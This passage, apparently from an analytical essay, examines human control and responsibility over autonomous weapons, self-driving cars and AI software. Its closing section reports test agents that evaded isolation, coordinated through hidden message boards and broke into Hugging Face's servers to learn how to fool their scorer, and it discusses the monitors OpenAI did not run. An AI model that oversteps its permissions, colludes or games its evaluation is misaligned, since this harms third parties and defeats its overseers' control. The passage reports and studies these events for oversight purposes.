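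This duty may be difficult to carry out. Commanders already have to answer for target recommendations from AI systems they did not build, according to an advocate for clearer standards writing on The Cove, an Australian Army website. Schieman therefore expects that commanders will have to show more foresight and competence. He thinks it is more frightening for many people to share the blame for a machine's killings than for nobody to bear it.

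### Whether armies enforce it

Superiors are more likely to step in if they will face consequences for doing nothing. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that the people who design and use autonomous weapons should accept responsibility in advance for harm they can't predict. They call this a moral gambit and restrict it to non-lethal weapons. It depends on armed forces being willing to hold those people to account when such harm occurs.

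There are reasons to doubt that a chain of command holds people accountable. On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of law, and the Defense Secretary accepted a recommendation from two senior commanders to punish nobody. In a 2014 report on civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Amnesty International blamed a system in which commanders decided whether cases went to trial, even when their own judgment might be in question. Since the end of 2023, independent military prosecutors in the United States have decided whether cases of murder and some other serious crimes go to trial.

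The incentive that Amnesty described is stronger evidence than the Kabul strike. If everyone involved in the strike made an honest and reasonable mistake, it was right not to punish them, and the outcome shows only that the Pentagon thought so. But commanders who investigate their subordinates may uncover their own failures too, which gives them a reason not to investigate. An army with this incentive could give its commanders effective control over autonomous weapons and still have few who would use that control.

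Strict enforcement could make commanders too cautious. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) say its officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a dangerous drug but not for delaying a good one. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, says his team was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor found the data compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Commanders who expect to be blamed in the same way might not use an autonomous weapon even when it would save lives.

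Peacekeeping gives some support to this worry. Twenty years after UN troops failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, the lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver complained that peacekeepers still feared penalties for acting more than for failing to act. Command responsibility partly corrects for this by punishing omissions, but only failures to deal with crimes by one's own side. A commander who leaves a useful weapon unused, and so fails to protect civilians from the enemy, doesn't violate it.

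### Whether commanders feel responsible

Oimann and Salatino compare command responsibility for military AI with psychological research on blame and the feeling of being in charge. They draw on an experiment in which Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented people in Japan, Germany and the United States with Sparrow's case of a weapon that commits a war crime. People in Germany and the United States held the commander more responsible for sending an autonomous weapon than for sending a human pilot, while people in Japan held the commander equally responsible in both cases. So the public seems willing to hold a commander responsible for what a machine does.

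However, people blamed the commander who sent the machine less than they blamed a human pilot who committed the crime. Oimann and Salatino infer that when a machine replaces the pilot, some of the pilot's responsibility does not pass to the commander. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's work suggests another explanation, which Oimann and Salatino mention. A pilot who knowingly kills surrendering soldiers does something worse than a commander who takes a risk, so there may be less blame to assign, in which case no responsibility is missing.

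The participants were also willing to hold the weapon itself responsible. Oimann and Salatino worry that superiors could exploit this by scapegoating machines, and might then use the machines too often. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) raises a similar concern about software that comes between leaders and the use of force. It warns that confidence scores and approval procedures can make violence seem technically authorized, so that leaders no longer feel responsible for it.

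The evidence on how commanders feel is less clear. Oimann and Salatino say that people in Caspar and colleagues' scanner experiment rated themselves more responsible when a robot carried out their orders than when a human did, but the experiment did not establish that difference. In another result, brain areas associated with empathy were less active in people who ordered someone else to deliver a shock than in people who chose to deliver it themselves, although both were equally free to decide.

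As Oimann and Salatino say, none of this settles who is responsible, since people can be responsible for things they don't feel responsible for. This matters more for virtual control, which depends on what a superior is disposed to do. A superior who feels less for the victims may be slower to call off an attack. But no participant in Caspar and colleagues' experiment had to watch a delegate at work and decide when to step in.

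## How much control people have over military systems in use

Philosophers who discuss the patrolling drone usually assume it has one commander and one order. Who has control is a more complicated question in practice, because real attacks involve many more decisions, made by people who may never meet, and because armies also use a lot of software that recommends targets but leaves the attack to humans.

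### A bombing mission step by step

Ekelhof (2019) argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. She made the same argument for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people who work on targeting.

Her example is an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The bombs steer themselves by GPS to coordinates that someone has entered. Before takeoff the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact points to hit, the weapons to use, the weather forecast and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined and approved the target.

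Air forces divide what follows into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find the compound, the pilot flies to where the bombs can reach it. Fixing normally means confirming that the target is the right one, but tonight clouds hide it, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier checks. The compound needs little tracking because buildings don't move. In the target phase, a crew would usually consider the law, the danger to civilians and the risk to friendly troops. Here the staff have already done this, and because they expect little harm to civilians, they may let the pilot attack without asking again. In the engage phase, the aircraft's computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb flies to the coordinates. In the assess phase, the pilot can often report only that the bomb hit, and others have to find out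 what it destroyed.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or considers whether bombing it is lawful. Article 36, which first demanded meaningful human control, says that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without being aware of the situation, is not human control in any substantive sense. But Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to ask only about the pilot, because many people make the important decisions at different times, some before anyone has considered which weapon to use. She calls this *distributed control*, and warns that rules based on a misunderstanding of how militaries choose targets could weaken existing law. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes a similar point with an imagined autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants. Public discussion concentrates on the operator and neglects the weapon's designers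 and the planner who authorized its use in the area.

Under Himmelreich's definition, the pilot has quite a lot of control, because a bomb hits these coordinates if the pilot presses the switch and not otherwise. The commander has the same control as long as the pilot obeys. But the pilot does not control whether the bomb hits a legitimate target. If some families had taken shelter in the compound an hour earlier, the pilot would have pressed the switch anyway. Whether the mission meets the tracking condition therefore depends on how recent the intelligence is and whether anyone could still call off the attack. The tracing condition is easier to meet, since the commander who approved the target presumably knows what such bombs do and expects to answer for the result.

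Ekelhof's example supports Wood's view that the person nearest the weapon may have little control, and that much of the control comes earlier. But it doesn't show that the patrolling drone is just another case of distributed control, because many people shared the work of choosing the compound as a target, whereas the choice of the surrendering column was left to the drone after the people involved had finished their work.

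Ekelhof also describes faster missions, in which the pilot may take off knowing only which area to patrol and for how long, and learns of targets during the flight. Commanders pass on only the information the attack requires, so the pilot may not know what kind of target it is or why the commanders want to hit it. That pilot knows about as little as the drone's commander does. But other people still pick the targets and can take account of what has changed since takeoff.

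### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system's computer had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Human operators supervised the batteries and had the authority to stop a launch.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as a complicated series of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the equipment for telling friend from enemy failed, and the army's practice was to rely on the automated settings by default.

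If we count canceling a launch as an order, the operators had control by Himmelreich's definition, because each aircraft would have survived if and only if they had canceled. But the batteries failed the tracking condition. The army's reason for firing was that an enemy was attacking, and neither the computer nor the crew responded to the fact that these aircraft were friendly. Whether the batteries met the tracing condition depends on whether anyone both understood how readily the computer mistook aircraft for missiles and accepted responsibility for relying on it.

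The operators also lacked virtual control. They had the power to correct the mistake but didn't notice it, and their habit of relying on the automated settings probably made them less likely to look for mistakes. Wood could still say that the army controlled the batteries by choosing how to run them. That seems right, but this choice gave the army control over the risk to friendly aircraft, not over which aircraft the batteries fired at.

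The value of a veto depends on how well the operator can tell mistaken targets from correct ones. Suppose a defense system classifies 1,000 objects as enemy missiles, but 20 of them are friendly aircraft. An operator who cancels one launch in ten at random saves two aircraft on average and lets 98 missiles through. An operator who can usually tell the difference might cancel 18 of the 20 mistaken launches and only 10 of the other 980. Both have the same power to intervene, and the second uses it 28 times instead of 100, but only the second makes the system's launches depend on whether the target is a friend or an enemy.

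People can also make a system worse by overriding it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment. They had more control than the Patriot operators in the sense that they formed their own view and acted on it, but the ship would have been more responsive to the relevant reasons if they had deferred to the machine.

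### The reports about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), gives figures from such reports. Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. Operators had to approve or reject each target before a strike, but many came to trust the program so much that they took as little as 20 seconds. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

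The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it had approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, the army's principle is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

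The reports could be true even if this principle is followed, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the final decision. The principle guarantees officers what Aghion and Tirole, writing about companies, call formal authority, which is the right to decide. The reports are about whether officers also have real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

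If the reports are accurate, the officer who approves a strike has more control by Himmelreich's definition than the commander of the patrolling drone. The army attacks this particular person if the officer says yes and not if the officer says no, as long as no colleague would approve the name instead. But 20 seconds is hardly enough to find out whether the person is a militant, so the officer's answer depends almost entirely on the program's output. If the program is wrong, requiring the officer's approval will not make the army respond to the fact that it is about to kill a civilian. Wood would call this will-offloading. Although a human approves every attack, the arrangement may fail every account of control except the one based on dependence.

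If the army's version is right, the analysts decide who is a target based on their own investigation. They could then recognize and correct the program's mistakes, and the army could meet the tracking condition.

Kahn and colleagues suggest a third possibility. In a note based on reporting in the *Washington Post*, they say that the claim about operators having only seconds was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept. Suppose a program accurately rates how likely each person is to be a militant. Among 1,000 people it rates at 90 percent, about 100 are not militants, compared with about 10 among 1,000 people it rates at 99 percent. The commander who decides which rating is high enough therefore has great control over how many civilians the army will target by mistake, even without looking at any names.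 Wood would say that this commander is in the policy loop. Choosing a rating also has to be justified in the same way as choosing to send a drone on a thousand missions, since some mistakes are practically certain.

Faster targeting raises a different problem, even when the system makes no errors. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them. Armies have often attacked fewer targets than they lawfully could, partly because they couldn't find more. In his illustration, human analysts find a hundred legitimate targets in a year, and an AI system finds fifty a day.

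Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using the Maven Smart System, an American program that helps identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand people in the 2003 Iraq war. In this year's war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received information within minutes that used to take hours or days.

An officer may examine each of these targets carefully and still have no control over the total destruction, because nobody has to approve the total. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest that the law could presume a strike is illegal if it relies on such a system and harms more than a fixed number of civilians, or could forbid strikes that harm civilians unless the target is especially valuable. Shereshevsky admits that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. He also says that nobody yet knows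 whether armies without these systems would cause much less destruction in a war between bitter enemies.

### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

The 20-second approvals raise a worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that this bias can erode people's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, in which people prefer their own judgment despite evidence that the machine's is better.

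Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they made ten real identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After each answer, they usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep their answer or change it. The advice could be right or wrong, and the adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

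Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of doing so. The chance rose to 25 percent among people with a little more knowledge and experience and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The estimate for the best-informed people is probably the least certain, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about a third of the maximum for knowledge and experience.

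The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a sign of bias. Kahn and colleagues therefore looked at wrong advice separately. In 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They focused on the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice from an AI 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the other group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether it was an AI or a human, while the amount of testing made almost no difference to the public.

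Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but their experiment can't show this. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, when people had seen much more of AI. They also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, however, and the difference they found remained. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

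Both the cadets and the public appeared to reject correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. They rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the trials, while the cadets accepted wrong advice in 4 percent and the public in 9 percent. This comparison probably exaggerates how averse they were to the advice, because the trials seem to include many in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 trials by cadets, and there would have been only about 524 easier trials with an AI adviser, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine versions of a round.

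The experiment in *Black Box Warfare*, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is closer to the Lavender case. They built a realistic copy of a targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the basis for a recommendation. Shereshevsky says they found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study.

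This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendations to a person's, but weaker evidence that they check the machine's recommendations. If officers approved 95 percent of the strikes that humans recommended and 90 percent of those that a program recommended, they would show algorithm aversion by this measure, but they might still be approving nearly everything without much thought. Participants also knew that researchers were studying them, and they were not working through thousands of names during a war. The finding that explanations increase trust in the system is welcome only if people trust it more when it is right.

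The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* reports simulations in which people had to decide whether to use lethal force. Its results suggest that users may sometimes disregard a decision aid's output entirely. It seems people can rely too much or too little on the same kind of software, depending on the task, their training and what they know about the software.

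All of these experiments required participants to give an answer, so none reproduces the position of the Patriot operators, who had to interrupt something that would otherwise go ahead. Kahn and colleagues say that their design couldn't measure failures to act when a system gives no warning. They also cite a review that found people make more errors of a similar kind with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Supervision is therefore least reliable when the machine is good, because the person watching has little to correct and gets out of the habit of checking.

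### The American directive

The main American rule is the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't require a human to approve each attack, and its definition of autonomous weapons includes both those that people can override and those they can't.

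The directive relies mostly on decisions that people make before they use a weapon. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Exceptions include systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack while an operator supervises. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and the people who use them need training. A weapon should complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it should stop or prompt an operator for further instructions.

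This is close to Wood's account. The commander who launches an anti-tank weapon at night, restricted to one square on the map, could satisfy the directive without learning which vehicles it hit. Requiring the weapon to stop or ask for instructions adds some protection, but only if it can detect that it has gone beyond its commander's intent. A drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets does not detect this.

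The directive requires judgment rather than control. Judgment concerns how well a person decides, and a person can decide well about something they then can't control, as the mountain rescue commander may have done. So an army could comply with the directive even if nobody controlled the particular outcome. The word "appropriate" leaves the army to work out how much judgment each weapon needs.

### The negotiations in Geneva

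International rules would have to come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. For three years, a group of government experts worked under a mandate to produce "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature" (UN transcript, 2026), meaning the contents of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states took part in the agreement.

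The central phrase in the drafts was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that prohibited the use of weapons operating without such control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that by January 2026 the draft required states to preserve this control but did not clearly prohibit them from using weapons that lack it. Human Rights Watch also objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement for the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for them.

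The treaty's members then held a Review Conference from November 16 to 20, where they gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

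About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. There is currently no specific treaty on autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them.

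### Judgement and control in the drafts

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" does not specify what people are supposed to control. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The commander in Himmelreich's Command 2 is in the same position, with control over a risk but not over the particular outcome. A state that wants to use such weapons can argue that control over the risk is enough in this context, and a state that wants to ban them can disagree.

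The group's chair raised almost the same question. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, an organisation that follows the negotiations, records him asking whether people could in some situations exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects and attacks a target. Wood would say they could, but campaigners who demand control over individual attacks would disagree.

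"Context-appropriate" fits the tracking condition better than it fits Himmelreich's definition. The tracking condition is stricter when more is at stake, so a weapon in a city would have to meet a higher standard than one at sea, while Himmelreich's definition is equally strict in every context. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, and the phrase in the drafts doesn't include that requirement. A commander might exercise judgement and control throughout while ignoring the most important moral reasons.

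The words that Human Rights Watch wanted to restore would have helped address several of the philosophers' concerns. Requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable would exclude the unpredictable machines that Matthias described. Requiring the effects to be explainable to the people responsible for the weapon would help those people give the families of the dead the answer that Sparrow thinks they deserve. It would also help to meet the first half of the tracing condition, which concerns understanding.

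Some of this remained elsewhere in the draft. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed measures to help users understand how a system functions. In its statement on *Box V* (2026), it also welcomed a provision that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. By itself, such a provision meets only the second half of the tracing condition, which concerns accepting responsibility.

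Small changes of wording can matter too. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one revision replaced "user" with "operator". If an operator is the person at the controls, the new word refers to the F-16 pilot rather than the planners, who knew far more about the target. A UN transcript of another session records that Greece accepted "control and human judgment" in place of the original order. "Human" then describes only the judgment, but Greece agreed because the text made clear that humans also exercise the control.

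Lavender would probably fall outside such an agreement. The drafts cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, while Lavender leaves the approval to an officer, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on it. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge governments to look beyond autonomous weapons. They argue that bias, errors and speed can distort human oversight even when the software only gives advice.

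## Control over automated cars and software agents

Like the Patriot crews, a person behind the wheel of an automated car must monitor a machine that is usually right and intervene when it is wrong, often for hours and with little else to do. The company that built the car has already decided how much depends on that person's attention.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

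| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and held off braking for one second | Kept looking down |
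| About 1.0 | Was still holding off | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Took hold of the steering wheel |

The car never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. They expected the operator to handle a real emergency, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

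A signal when the car recognized the emergency would probably have come too late, because the operator had only 1.2 seconds to react. About 19 minutes earlier, when the system warned her that it was disengaging, she took three seconds to take control. She could have saved Herzberg only if she had already been watching the road. NTSB found that while the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

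The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. If so, the operator came close to having control, in Himmelreich's sense, over whether Herzberg died, since the outcome depended on whether the operator braked. Like the Patriot crews, the operator lacked virtual control because she did not notice that the machine needed correcting.

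Uber had control over how likely such a death was. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, which shut off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. If two operators each looked away 34 percent of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12 percent of the time.

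After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history even when it reclassified the object. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber could have made such changes earlier without knowing anything about Herzberg, and doing so would have reduced the risk on every trip.

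The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and failure to address "automation complacency" as contributing factors. Automation complacency is related to automation bias and occurs when people stop checking a machine that rarely needs checking. The agency does not assign blame. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The only person convicted was therefore the operator, who could have prevented this particular death, although the company had far more control over the risk.

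### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. He dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

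In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Reuters (2025) reported compensatory damages of $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and punitive damages of $200 million against the company. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Tesla argued that no system of this kind could have prevented the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepted that McGee had been negligent. But he argued that Tesla let drivers behave recklessly by not switching Autopilot off when they became distracted, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to rely on it too much, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. He was objecting to the limits Tesla had set on when and how people could use the system.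 Tesla might have been responsible for those limits even if Autopilot could not have recognized the danger in time.

The jury's percentages measure how badly McGee and Tesla each used their control, not how much they had. McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road. If Schreiber was right, Tesla could also have prevented it, by making the car hand back control or slow down once McGee stopped paying attention. Each might then have been able to prevent all of the harm.

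A company's liability also depends on who gets hurt. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had been the plaintiff, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, even though Tesla would have had the same control over the car.

Earlier juries had been less willing to assign responsibility beyond the driver. After two trials that Tesla won, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Carrier Management (2023) that jurors still held the human in the driver's seat ultimately responsible. One of those juries had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, so it did not consider whether Autopilot's design encouraged misuse.

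Tesla has appealed. In November 2026 it was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports the appeal, saying the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

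This resembles the argument that a later human act breaks the causal chain. But Hart and Honoré's principle requires that act to be free, deliberate and informed, and McGee did not mean to hit anyone. The plaintiffs also say that he was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, he was not fully informed either. If the main danger of a driver-assistance system is that drivers will stop paying attention, the maker can hardly treat their inattention as an outside event. Manufacturers have a better case where a driver defeats reasonable safeguards, since no company can prevent every kind of recklessness.

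### A company and its software

The law already defines the control a company has when it delegates to a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. This control is a right to give instructions, which the principal keeps even if she never uses it or the agent disobeys. It is therefore closer to Aghion and Tirole's formal authority than to control over outcomes.

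The law also holds principals liable for some acts they did not control. An employer may have to pay for a crash that a delivery driver causes at work, even if it told the driver to slow down. Under the Restatement, a computer program is an instrument of the people who use it and cannot be an agent. On this view, a company whose software deals with customers cannot shift blame to the software as a separate delegate.

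After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards, which contradicted another page on the website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

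Air Canada decided whether a chatbot should answer questions about fares, and it could have tested the answers or sent customers to the correct page, so the tribunal did not need to find that the airline controlled this particular answer. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows how negligence law can hold a company responsible for a risk it controlled without proof that it could have predicted each sentence.

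In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening tools rejected his job applications because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. In 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of a larger group. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated. But the rulings suggest that using a supplier adds another party who may be held responsible for a decision, without making the software itself a party.

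### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Air Canada's chatbot could do little except answer questions. But in July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

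OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the instructions required each agent to use one specified weakness and stated that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete that way.

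The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. By then they knew how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They expected an automated scorer to check their methods, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

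The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report and Wijk and colleagues let readers compare the agents' actions with when people noticed them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
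| June 27 | After an alert, on-call staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 to 7 | OpenAI deals with a compromised internal service, which also erases the agents' messages, and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents in a new test set up another message board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the agents that are still active |
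| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| July 19 and 20 | After another alert, OpenAI stops the tests and connects its agents to the attack |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them unexpectedly, but they don't know what it was. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17, three days before it found out that its own agents were involved.

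### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI controlled the deployment, since these agents would not have attacked anyone without its decision to run the test. Under Himmelreich's definition, however, OpenAI did not control the particular outcome, because a similar test might have ended with no message board, or with a board and no attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had a great deal of control over the risk that the agents would compromise the systems around them. The agents ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In an experiment, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise those systems. OpenAI designed the experiment after the event and ran it itself, so the figure may not hold in other conditions.

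There was a reason for turning off some safeguards, since a test of what a model can do is misleading if a filter blocks its attempts. But this does not explain the lack of monitoring, which would not have made the test any less accurate. OpenAI had programs that read a model's written reasoning and report dangerous behavior, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

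OpenAI had also set limits beforehand, as Wood recommends, but these were software barriers, and it was testing agents for their ability to defeat software. Such limits provide control only as long as the delegate can't defeat them, and a developer testing a new model doesn't yet know whether it can.

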